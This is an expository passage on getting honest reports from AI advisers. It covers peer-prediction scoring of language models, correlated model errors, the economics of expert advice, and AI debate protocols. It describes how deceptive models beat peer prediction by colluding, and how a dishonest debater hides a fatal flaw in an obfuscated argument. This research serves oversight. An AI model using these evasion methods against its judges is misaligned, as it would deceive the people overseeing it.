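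Chen, Zhu and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, honesty is a dominant strategy with at least two judges and four questions. They report that their system improved factual accuracy by more than 10% over existing methods on standard question sets. But their learning procedure keeps each model near a reference policy, such as truthful reporting, and it rewards the answer-writing model for matching the judges' majority vote.

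Schemes that use many questions have two weaknesses of their own. Advisers who all swap the words "favorable" and "unfavorable" earn exactly as much as honest ones. Advisers can also earn more than honest ones by agreeing about something irrelevant. Suppose half the plans are longer than ten pages, and two advisers approve the long ones and reject the short ones. They always agree on the same plan and agree half the time across different plans, so each earns 0.5 instead of 0.08. They needn't conspire if both happen to prefer long documents.

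### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to models that write long answers, of 300 to 1,000 words. Several models answer the same question, and another model acts as evaluator. The evaluator assigns a probability to one model's answer, A_t, first on its own and then after reading a different model's answer, A_s. The model that wrote A_s receives

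log Pr(A_t | A_s) − log Pr(A_t).

The evaluator receives three earlier questions with both models' answers so that it can learn how the answers relate to each other, and it never has to identify which answer is right.

With a common prior, the expected score for honest models is the mutual information between their answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. Distorting an answer cannot increase this information, so honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. Qiu and colleagues also prove that honesty remains approximately an equilibrium when priors differ, if there are enough models and evaluators and their priors come from the same distribution.

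To test the method in training, the researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs, using an evaluator of only 135 million parameters to compute the scores. The questions came from a set of 37,079 across 85 subjects. The training never used the correct answers, but it recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost and worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

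Peer prediction even seemed to detect deception better when the evaluator was weaker. Models that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the answering models were over 100 times larger than the evaluator. Qiu and colleagues explain that an evaluator that can't answer the question itself relies more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer worsens its prediction more and earns a lower score. They found a similar trend with a model that wasn't instructed to deceive but had learned to mislead people during ordinary RLHF.

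Their other results are less uniform. Scores from a 0.5-billion-parameter evaluator had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness, but with a 7-billion-parameter evaluator the correlation was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher. A direct judge of the same size reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues note that such correlations are low partly because correctness is a yes-or-no variable. When they averaged by subject, the correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In head-to-head comparisons, the honest version of a model outscored the deceptive version on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pairing. Some of the best results came from evaluators larger than the models they scored.

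The theorems also consider only one model deviating at a time. With four models and a 7-billion-parameter evaluator, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored better. A smaller evaluator was more resistant to deception, though its results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive. Collusion therefore remains a problem. Della Penna acknowledges the same problem for schemes that exclude an adviser's own report from the label used to score it.

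### When honest advisers share a mistake

Advisers can undermine peer prediction by honestly reporting a mistake they share. Suppose they all learned about databases from the same outdated manual, and the plan has a fault that the manual overlooks. One adviser finds the fault but is 90% sure that the second adviser will miss it. Under the payments in the table, its expected payment is −0.64 for saying "unfavorable" and −0.43 for saying "favorable", so it does better by repeating the shared mistake.

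Language models learn from much the same text, so this could happen often. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models won't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5% right.

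*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. By the same measure, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes across three sets of questions. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

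Asking models to predict each other's answers doesn't reliably expose these mistakes. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested a later rule of Prelec's, which picks the answer that is more common than respondents predicted. On a small set of expert-level questions, the opposite of the rule's choice was right 80% of the time, but on other sets it did no better than chance. The models predicted one another's answers better than they identified the truth. The experiment didn't reward the models for honesty, so it doesn't test the truth serum's incentives, but it does cast doubt on the information the serum would elicit.

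Qiu and colleagues also checked whether their method simply favors whatever most models say. They repeated the deception tests with models from different families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and the advantage of weak evaluators persisted. This is good evidence that the method doesn't just count similar answers. But the tests compared honest answers with deliberate lies, and didn't isolate cases where the honest models shared a misconception.

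They also argue that a model that solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so its answer may help predict their mistakes. This helps the adviser who found the fault only if it can explain the fault in its report and the evaluator can infer from the explanation that other advisers will miss it. That would probably be difficult for an evaluator with 135 million parameters. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader theory of why models can improve by making their answers predict one another. In this theory, the useful information comes from the models' original training, so the method should work where that training gave the models expectations close to the truth.

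Choosing advisers from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge the same claims. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found the same drop in correlation when they paired models from different families, using simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activations. The share that both accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of classifier and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

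They also devised a check that needs no correct answers. It presents each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, the check cannot distinguish their mistake from agreement on the truth.

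## What economists found about interested experts, evidence and competition

Decision-makers often can't use payment formulas. A legislature hearing from lobbyists, or a court hearing from lawyers, can't score its informants and has to learn what it can from people who care about the decision itself. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s. They found that how much the decision-maker can learn depends mainly on whether the experts can prove what they say, and on how far the experts' interests differ from the decision-maker's and from each other's.

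### Talk that costs nothing and proves nothing

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied an expert who observes a number, sends a listener a message about it, and is affected by the listener's decision. Economists call this cheap talk because sending the message doesn't itself make the expert better or worse off, and nobody can verify what it says.

Suppose the company must decide what share of its testing budget to spend on the migration. The right share, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A testing contractor knows θ and the company doesn't. If the company spends a, it loses (a − θ)², while the contractor loses (a − θ − b)², because the contractor wants the company to spend b more than θ. Both know that b is 0.1.

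If the company took the contractor at its word, the contractor would report θ + 0.1. If the company subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, the contractor would add 0.2. No exact report survives this reasoning, but a vague one can. Suppose the contractor says "low" when θ is below some cut c and "high" when it is above. The company answers "low" by spending c/2, the average of θ in that range, and "high" by spending (1 + c)/2. At θ = c the contractor must be indifferent between the two messages, so the spending it would like, c + b, must lie halfway between them:

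c + b = ½ · [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1 the cut is at 0.3, and the company spends 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A contractor who sees θ = 0.3 would like the company to spend 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. The contractor prefers 0.15 when θ is below the cut and 0.65 when it is above, so it never gains by sending the wrong message.

The upper range is 0.7 long and the lower one 0.3, a difference of 4b. The "high" range has to be wide, since otherwise the contractor would say "high" too readily. With more than two messages, each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. Three messages would therefore need a total length of more than 0.4 + 0.8, which exceeds 1, so a contractor with a bias of 0.1 can use at most two messages. Once b reaches 1/4, the upper of two ranges would have to be at least 1 longer than the lower one, which leaves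 no room for the lower one. The company then learns nothing and spends 0.5 whatever the contractor says.

Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibrium messages take this form, giving only a range, for a wide class of preferences. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

The vagueness hurts both sides. The company's expected loss is 0.083 with no advice and 0.031 with two messages, and it would be zero with full honesty. The contractor's expected loss is always 0.01 more than the company's, so before it learns θ, it too would prefer full honesty. But it can't credibly promise to be honest, because once it knows θ it gains by exaggerating. There is also always an equilibrium in which the company ignores the contractor, which then has no reason to say anything informative.

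### Evidence that an adviser can withhold but not forge

The contractor would do better with something to show. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of verifiable evidence to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in which experts may withhold information but can't lie about it. (Bergemann and colleagues give AI systems' capabilities the same one-sided structure, following Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont's 1986 work on partial verification.)

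The main result in this setting is known as unraveling, and it goes back to Grossman's paper and to Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Suppose a laboratory has tested a vendor's migration plan and issued a certificate with a score from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The vendor can show the certificate or keep quiet, and wants the company to think as well of the plan as possible. If the company treated a silent vendor as average, with a score of 3, vendors with a 4 or a 5 would show their certificates. Only vendors with a 1, 2 or 3 would then stay silent, and their average is 2, so those with a 3 would show theirs too. That lowers the average among silent vendors to 1.5, so those with a 2 would also show theirs. Only vendors with a 1 have no reason to show their certificates, and the company can infer their score from their silence, so it learns every vendor's score without consulting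 a second expert or paying vendors to be honest.

The argument works only if the company knows that the vendor has a certificate, that showing it costs nothing, and which way the vendor is biased. Suppose half of all vendors never took the test, and the company can't tell which. If vendors with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, a silent vendor's expected score is about 2.6, because most silent vendors are untested. Vendors with a 3 or more still show their certificates, but those with a 1 or a 2 now do better by staying silent. A principal who asks an AI adviser for "any problems you found" similarly can't tell an adviser that found nothing from one that is keeping quiet about what it found.

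Unraveling also needs a listener who is suspicious when someone stays silent. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked whether competition could replace that suspicion. In *Sequential Advocacy*, Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) describe their unsophisticated decision-maker as one who learns only what somebody shows them and infers nothing from what is left out. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough to inform such a decision-maker, but that it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

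Suppose two vendors compete for the contract and each holds the complete file on both products. If the company is about to choose vendor A although the whole file favors B, B gains by showing the file. The company therefore can't end up with the wrong vendor, even if it believes whatever it last read. In general, this result requires that whenever the company is about to decide differently from how it would with all the evidence, somebody prefers the fully informed decision and can prove the case for it. If the whole file favors keeping the old database, neither vendor will say so, and adding a third vendor wouldn't help.

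### Several experts who can prove nothing

Competition between experts helps less when they have no evidence to show. In *A model of expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied a decision-maker who consults two experts who both know the state of the world and speak one after the other. They proved that the experts never reveal everything in a single round. Consulting both always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, but adds nothing if they are biased in the same direction. When their biases are opposed, giving them a chance to rebut can lead them to reveal everything.

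The order of speaking matters a great deal. Suppose a consultancy also knows θ and, like the contractor, wants the company to overspend on testing. If the two report at the same time, the company can spend the lower of their figures. Neither then gains by overstating while the other is honest, because the company will spend only the honest figure. Neither wants to understate either, because that would reduce the spending. But if the consultancy speaks after hearing the contractor, the contractor can overstate a little, knowing that the consultancy will want to match the overstated figure.

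Having experts report simultaneously only partly solves the problem. In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (1999) points out that two experts who talk beforehand can agree to overstate together, and that the equilibrium fails if there is even a tiny chance that an expert misreads θ. For experts with opposite biases who report simultaneously, Battaglini found that full honesty is an equilibrium exactly when the combined size of their biases is at most half the range of possible states. The decision-maker keeps them honest by choosing what to conclude when their reports disagree. This equilibrium also fails once experts can make mistakes, because a disagreement may then be an innocent error, and the decision-maker is no longer free to choose what to conclude from it.

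Whether a principal should seek experts with opposite biases depends on what the principal can do with their reports. In *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, the principal chooses between the experts' proposals. In that setting, a second expert can help even if it is at least as biased as the first, and the principal prefers equal biases to opposite ones.

### Asking each expert the right question

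All these results assume the company is choosing a single number. Battaglini (2002) proved that when the company is choosing two or more numbers, two experts can generally reveal everything, however large their biases.

In the simplest case, the company must choose both a testing budget and the hours of downtime. The contractor wants too much testing but agrees with the company about downtime, while a hosting firm wants too much downtime but agrees about testing. The company asks the contractor only about downtime and the hosting firm only about testing, so neither has a reason to lie. Battaglini, drawing on earlier work by David Austen-Smith, describes a similar pattern in the US House of Representatives' 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act, when environmental groups supplied data on health and almost ignored the economy, and the car industry did the reverse.

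The method also works when no expert agrees with the company on either number. Suppose the contractor would like two units more testing and one hour more downtime than is right. The company can let the contractor's report move the decision only along a line on which each extra unit of testing comes with two fewer hours of downtime. If the report moves the decision t units along this line from the right one, its squared distance from what the contractor wants is

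(2 − t)² + (1 + 2t)² = 5 + 5t²,

which is smallest at t = 0. The contractor dislikes the right decision, but every alternative within its reach is worse. The company finds a similar line for the hosting firm, and the two reports together fix both numbers, provided that the experts' biases don't lie along the same line. If they do, the two lines coincide, and the reports leave one direction undetermined.

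The equilibrium depends on the direction of each expert's bias, not its size. It survives occasional mistakes by the experts because every pair of reports points to some possible state, so the company never has to explain a contradiction. Battaglini shows that it also survives collusion if losses are quadratic, as they are here, because whenever the experts agree on a joint lie, at least one of them gains by departing from it.

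The theorem still requires strong conditions. The company must know the direction of each expert's bias, because a question chosen for the wrong direction lets the expert gain by lying. Both experts must also know the state, and Battaglini's model assumes that the state can take any value.

### Why two advocates can cost less than one neutral investigator

In the work described so far, the experts already know the answer. Often someone has to search for it, and the principal has to give them an incentive to do so. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) uses this need for incentives to explain why courts and governments employ people to argue for one side.

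In the model as Beniers and colleagues restate it, the company can bring the migration forward, postpone it, or keep the planned date. There may be a good reason to hurry, such as a failing disk in the old system, and there may also be a good reason to wait, such as a fault in the plan. If investigators find only one of these reasons, the company acts on it. If they find both or neither, it keeps the date. Investigators can't forge or hide what they find, but nobody can prove in court how hard they looked or what they found, so their pay can depend only on the decision.

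Suppose each search costs the investigator 1 and succeeds with probability 0.4, and the company hires one person to search on both sides. Finding evidence on both sides leaves the date unchanged, just as not searching would, so the company must pay for a change of date. But an investigator who has found a reason to hurry would then rather not find a reason to wait. Searching on one side changes the date 40% of the time, and searching on both sides raises this to only 48%. To make the extra 8 percentage points worth the cost of a second search, the company must pay 12.5 for each change, or 6 on average, for work that costs 2.

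Hiring two advocates solves the problem. One looks only for reasons to hurry and is paid only if the company brings the date forward. The other looks only for reasons to delay and is paid only if the company postpones. Each advocate has a 24% chance of being paid, because that is how often one finds something and the other doesn't, so a payment of about 4.2 just covers the cost of searching on average. The company pays an average of 2 in total for the two searches, instead of the 6 it would pay a single investigator. If each search succeeded more than half the time, no payment based on the company's decision could persuade a single investigator to make both.

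The saving comes from the restriction on pay. If the company could pay directly for each piece of evidence, a single investigator would have no reason to stop halfway. *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts that reward the information itself, and finds that hiring people who favor a side is still cheaper than hiring impartial ones.

Timing can reduce the saving. Beniers and colleagues divide the search into two periods. If one advocate finds a reason to hurry in the first period, the other can no longer win a postponement and will stop looking unless the company also pays when the date is kept. But then an advocate may be paid without doing any work. They show that the company can avoid overpaying by having the advocates search in turn and setting the second one's terms after seeing what the first has found. The decision then takes longer, or each side gets less time to search.

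### Designing a debate for a listener with little time

Who presents the evidence would hardly matter if the company could hear all of it. Glazer and Rubinstein's *Debates and Decisions* (2001) studies what rules a listener should set when it has time for only a few arguments.

In their example, the right decision depends on five independent, equally important aspects. For the migration, these might be copying, speed, billing, backups and security. Each aspect favors either going ahead or postponing, and the company wants to follow the majority. One debater always argues for going ahead and the other for postponing, and both know which option each aspect favors. A debater can prove that an aspect favors its side if that is true, and can do nothing else. The company has time for two arguments in total and announces in advance which combinations of arguments will persuade it. The five aspects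 can favor the two options in 32 different combinations, and Glazer and Rubinstein count how many of these lead the company to the wrong decision.

Suppose only the debater for going ahead speaks. If any two favorable aspects are enough to win, the company wrongly goes ahead in all ten cases in which exactly two are favorable. The company makes fewer mistakes if it requires two favorable aspects from the same group, where one group is copying, speed and billing and the other is backups and security. Any three favorable aspects include such a pair, so the company never postpones wrongly, and it wrongly goes ahead in only four cases. No other rule for a single speaker does as well.

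Adding an opponent doesn't automatically help. If both debaters speak at the same moment, with one argument each, even the best rule gives the equivalent of five mistakes. If one speaks and the other answers, the company can get down to three with this rule:

| The debater for going ahead cites | The debater for postponing wins by answering with |
|---|---|
| Copying | Speed |
| Speed | Billing or security |
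| Billing | Backups |
| Backups | Speed or security |
| Security | Copying or backups |

The company now wrongly goes ahead if the only favorable aspects are either copying and speed or billing and backups. It wrongly postpones if the only favorable aspects are copying, billing and security.

What a debater chooses not to say is also informative, so the rule isn't arbitrary, even though all five aspects carry the same weight and each exchange leaves one argument on either side. Suppose the debater for going ahead cites copying and the opponent answers with billing. The company can infer that speed favors going ahead, because otherwise the opponent would have won by citing it. It then knows that two aspects favor going ahead and one favors postponing. Going ahead is right if at least one of the other two favors it, which has a probability of 75%. If the opponent answers with speed instead,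 the probability that going ahead is right is only 20%.

Under this rule, neither billing nor copying works as an answer to the other, so whichever argument comes first wins. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in their example has a pair of arguments like this, so a listener who gave each argument a fixed strength could never use an optimal rule.

Glazer and Rubinstein suspected that people already reason in this way. They asked 38 students in Tel Aviv to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, against an opponent who had just shown that it had declined in Bangkok. Half chose Manila as the best reply, and at most 21% chose each of Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. In another question, an opponent had quoted an expert's report on Tuesday's television programs. Of 58 students, 69% preferred to reply with Wednesday's report rather than Thursday's,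 though the two were equally favorable. Replying with Thursday's report suggests that Wednesday's supported the opponent. These were small classroom surveys, and Glazer and Rubinstein say the idea needs more testing.

The best rule is hard to use because it sounds strange in ordinary language. The company would have to tell debaters that a point about backups counts as an answer to one about billing, but a point about copying doesn't. It might prefer a rule that people can remember, such as answering each city with another from the same group, Asian or non-Asian. With two cities in one group and three in the other, this rule gives seven mistakes, and no debate that uses only those two categories does better. Requiring a single speaker to show two cities from the same group gives only four. So with simple rules, the company can make more mistakes by hearing an opponent than by questioning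 one side well.

If the debaters are allowed to make claims they can't prove, the company can avoid all mistakes while checking at most one aspect. The debater for going ahead names three aspects that it says are favorable, and the opponent wins only by proving that one of them isn't. If three aspects really are favorable, the debater names them and the opponent has no reply. If fewer are, any list of three contains a false claim, and the opponent exposes it. AI debate also relies on the judge having to examine only the point in dispute.

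The company's task in that last design is easy because everyone would recognize a proof that billing will fail. All of these models assume that everyone understands the evidence, and most also assume a listener who draws the right conclusion from every message and every silence. Milgrom and Roberts drop the inferences from silence, but even their naive decision-maker understands a document once someone presents it. A manager who can't read the database logs may not understand them even when an adviser presents them. If one adviser calls a line in the logs a fatal error and another calls it a routine warning, the manager has to decide how to interpret the line before drawing a conclusion from it.

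## Debate between two AI advisers before a weaker judge

When two advisers disagree about a line in the database logs, the manager can let them keep arguing. The first adviser says the line records a fatal error. The second replies that the same line appeared during last month's successful backup. The manager can't interpret the logs, but can open that backup's log and check whether the line is there. Proponents of AI debate want to train AI systems to narrow every disagreement to a claim this easy to check, so that a judge who knows far less than either adviser can still reward the one telling the truth.

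### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the game at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems receive a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each debater to maximize its chance of winning.

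In one example, someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one adviser no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because switching concedes that Bali is better than Alaska.

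All the possible points and counterpoints about a vacation form a tree far too large to show to the judge, and a debate follows only one path through it. The path is informative if both debaters are strong, because at every turn each picks the reply that most damages the other's case. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. An amateur can't evaluate two professionals' moves, but can watch them play and count the score, and the winner is probably the better player.

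In Glazer and Rubinstein's debates, a debater could make a point only by proving it. AI debaters can say anything, so Irving and colleagues' proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. If the claim holds, they hope that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, that training can find such an equilibrium, and that the resulting systems are about as capable as ones trained without safety measures. After training, the company could skip the debate and use an adviser's opening answer.

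### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues studied how far debate might extend the range of questions a judge can decide by replacing the human judge with a fast computer program and giving the debaters unlimited computing power. The program runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

On its own, the program can answer only questions that are easy to compute, a class that theorists call P. If one adviser may propose a solution for the program to check, the program can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as whether a timetable exists that suits every teacher. This class is NP. An opponent who may reply to the proposal extends the range further. Alice now wins if

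there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1,

where q is the question, x is her statement, y is Bob's reply and H is the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning that Alice is right. Every extra round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, debate reaches a class called PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the solution takes exponentially long.

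Counting prime numbers shows how debate works. There are 78,498 primes up to one million, but suppose Alice claims 78,499. She must also say how many are in the lower and upper halves of the range. If her two figures add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob identifies a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Apart from that test, the judge only has to check Alice's addition. Alice's best strategy is to give the correct count at the start, because Bob then has no winning reply.

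The same method works for any process with known, predictable steps. If the migration script runs a million steps, Alice describes the database at the halfway point and at the end, Bob says which half contains an error, and they keep halving that section until they disagree about a single step. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy, since they don't expect trainable systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They conclude from it that, at least in theory, a weak judge need not limit what strong debaters can teach.

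Computer scientists studied competing provers long before anyone applied them to AI safety. Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer's 1981 work on alternating machines contained the idea of all-powerful provers arguing before a fast verifier. In *Making Games Short* (1997), Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian used two competing provers to settle PSPACE problems in fewer rounds than the usual single-prover proofs need. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum (2013) studied competing provers as a way to get correct results from untrusted servers, an approach they called refereed delegation.

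### How little the judge has to read

Human time is expensive, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how many bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. In their method, Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. If the calculation consists of s elementary operations, each combining two bits into one, the judge needs log₂ s bits to read which operation Bob means. The judge then reads the result that Alice gave for it and its two inputs, for a total of

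log₂ s + 3.

For a calculation with a million operations, this comes to 23 bits.

The method covers every problem that debate can decide efficiently. The judge's procedure for deciding a debate is itself a calculation, so Alice can write it out and Bob can point to an error in it. The number of bits the judge reads then grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, and choosing at random which bits to read saves at most three bits.

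They conclude that an input of a million bits needs at least about 20 queries, however complex the problem is, and their own method may need more. A judge's procedure that takes a trillion operations needs 43, which is still tiny. But each query reads only one bit of a formal calculation, which is much less than asking a person to judge a paragraph of argument. Alice's transcript is also as long as the whole calculation, and Bob has to find the error in it. The proofs assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result holds without it.

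### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

An AI debater with ordinary computing power may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, ran debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they called the obfuscated-arguments problem.

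Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number 2,048 binary digits long. A quick test shows that it is a product of smaller primes, but finding those primes is far beyond either debater's ability. Alice claims that it has no smaller prime factors. She splits this into two claims, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it, and chooses X so that the two look equally plausible. Bob knows that at least one of them is false, but he can't reliably tell which, because if he could, he could find the factors by repeating the process.

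Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would defeat debate, because Bob could explain to the judge that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. But they also give a general recipe. Suppose both advisers know that the migration will fail, because every rehearsal has failed for reasons nobody understands. Alice wants to argue that it will succeed. She picks a statement that is as likely to be true as false, such as "the billing records will copy correctly", and makes two claims:

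1. The billing records will copy correctly.
2. If they do, the migration will succeed.

If the records will copy correctly, the second claim is false, because the migration fails anyway. If they won't, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition is never met. Either way, exactly one claim is false, and Bob has an even chance of choosing it. Alice can split each claim again in a similar way. After ten rounds of splitting, her argument has 1,024 parts, only one of which is false, and after twenty it has more than a million parts.

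The judge can't just reject long arguments in which every part matters, because honest arguments can look like that too. A dishonest opponent can say that a correct argument contains a mistake they can't find, which is what Bob truthfully says about Alice's. Checking individual parts is unlikely to tell an honest argument from a dishonest one, because almost every part of the dishonest one is also correct. Barnes and Christiano drew up honest physics arguments in which a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about the final steps to favor the honest side. They thought this much confidence was probably unreasonable to expect.

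The honest debater may also know the answer for reasons that don't fit into a step-by-step argument. An experienced engineer may recognize a failing migration from having seen hundreds of others, but that experience doesn't help them find the false part of Alice's argument.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only what a debater could have written out and had checked in full. This reduces the power of debate from PSPACE to MA, a much smaller complexity class that is roughly NP with a checker that may use randomness. A random search would still find the flaw if the argument were short enough, or if it were robust enough that its conclusion could be false only if it contained many errors. Later protocols use one or the other of these exceptions.

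### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, limit debate to arguments that the debaters can write out completely. One debater, Alice, writes down every step of her work, including a prediction of what a person would say wherever the work calls for human judgment. The other, Bob, names one step he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, asking a person at most one question.

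If the work takes T steps, an honest debater can win with about T log T steps of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions people must answer doesn't depend on T. Alice can't hide a flaw as she could before, because each step is simple enough for a person to judge, and Bob can predict that judgment. He only has to read through the steps until he finds a wrong one. For this kind of work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have turned the 2018 claim about lying and refuting lies into a theorem.

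The protocol also covers problems where Alice must come up with the solution herself. She proposes a migration plan and a step-by-step justification, and the two advisers then debate whether the justification would pass a full human review.

It relies on a rule called cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano had introduced to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous words. Under this rule, a debater or the judge can question a copy of a debater from an earlier point in the debate, which hasn't seen what was said later. If Alice says the plan includes "a backup", Bob can later ask a copy of her from that point which backup she meant. The copy doesn't know which answer would help Alice now, so Alice has to settle the details in advance or risk contradicting herself. With a language model, this only requires running the model again with the later messages removed.

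Since people often disagree, a fuller version of the protocol has Alice predict probabilities. In one example, she reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out because, she says, three-quarters of people would agree that it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters. If Bob doesn't object, the debaters jointly generate a random number that neither controls, which determines whether the study counts as flawed for the rest of the review.

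Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long task, so the proof assumes a limit on their combined effect. If no probability changes by more than ε, the probability of a final "yes" must change by less than Kε, for some number K. The number of human answers required grows with K². For some tasks K is as large as the number of steps, so the protocol saves no human effort. Even with K = 1, the published version requires about 20 million human answers about the disputed step, although a version that the researchers checked in the proof assistant Lean uses different constants. The theorem shows that this number needn't grow as tasks get longer, but it doesn't show that collecting that many answers is practical.

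The protocol's main drawback, though, is that it requires the full written argument. An AI system may solve a problem quickly with shortcuts it learned from enormous amounts of data, while an argument that people can follow may be far longer. Brown-Cohen and Irving discuss this gap in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024). If Alice's own reasoning has 1,000 steps and each would take another 1,000 to explain to a person, the full argument has a million. Obfuscated arguments become possible again if she writes only the first 1,000 steps and then expands one that Bob chooses. Bob may not know which step is wrong, because no person could check the steps as they stand and his own shortcuts may not be enough to check them either.

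### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the step-by-step expansion but give Bob an easier task. Their protocol first appeared in 2025, and the 2026 version corrects an error in how its main condition was defined. It works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true.
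3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They debate that subclaim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice gains points in proportion to the size of Bob's error if she is right about its direction, and loses points if she is wrong. Bob's score is the negative of hers.

Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says 90% is too low, and a person then judges that subclaim, she gains 0.1 if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, which averages to zero. Saying 90% is too high also averages to zero. Alice therefore can't profit from hiding the flaw, even though Bob hasn't found it.

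Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for every dishonest strategy. Whatever Alice does, Bob can use computing power comparable to hers to produce estimates that she can't distinguish from the truth on average. The construction runs Alice's strategy repeatedly and adjusts the estimates wherever she would have found an error. The computation required includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so Alice may split each claim into only a few subclaims.

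Bob can now wrongly reject an honest argument, even if his estimates are all close to the truth. If Alice's conclusion needs all ten subclaims and all ten are true, he can still give each a 90% chance of being true and claim that at least one is false.

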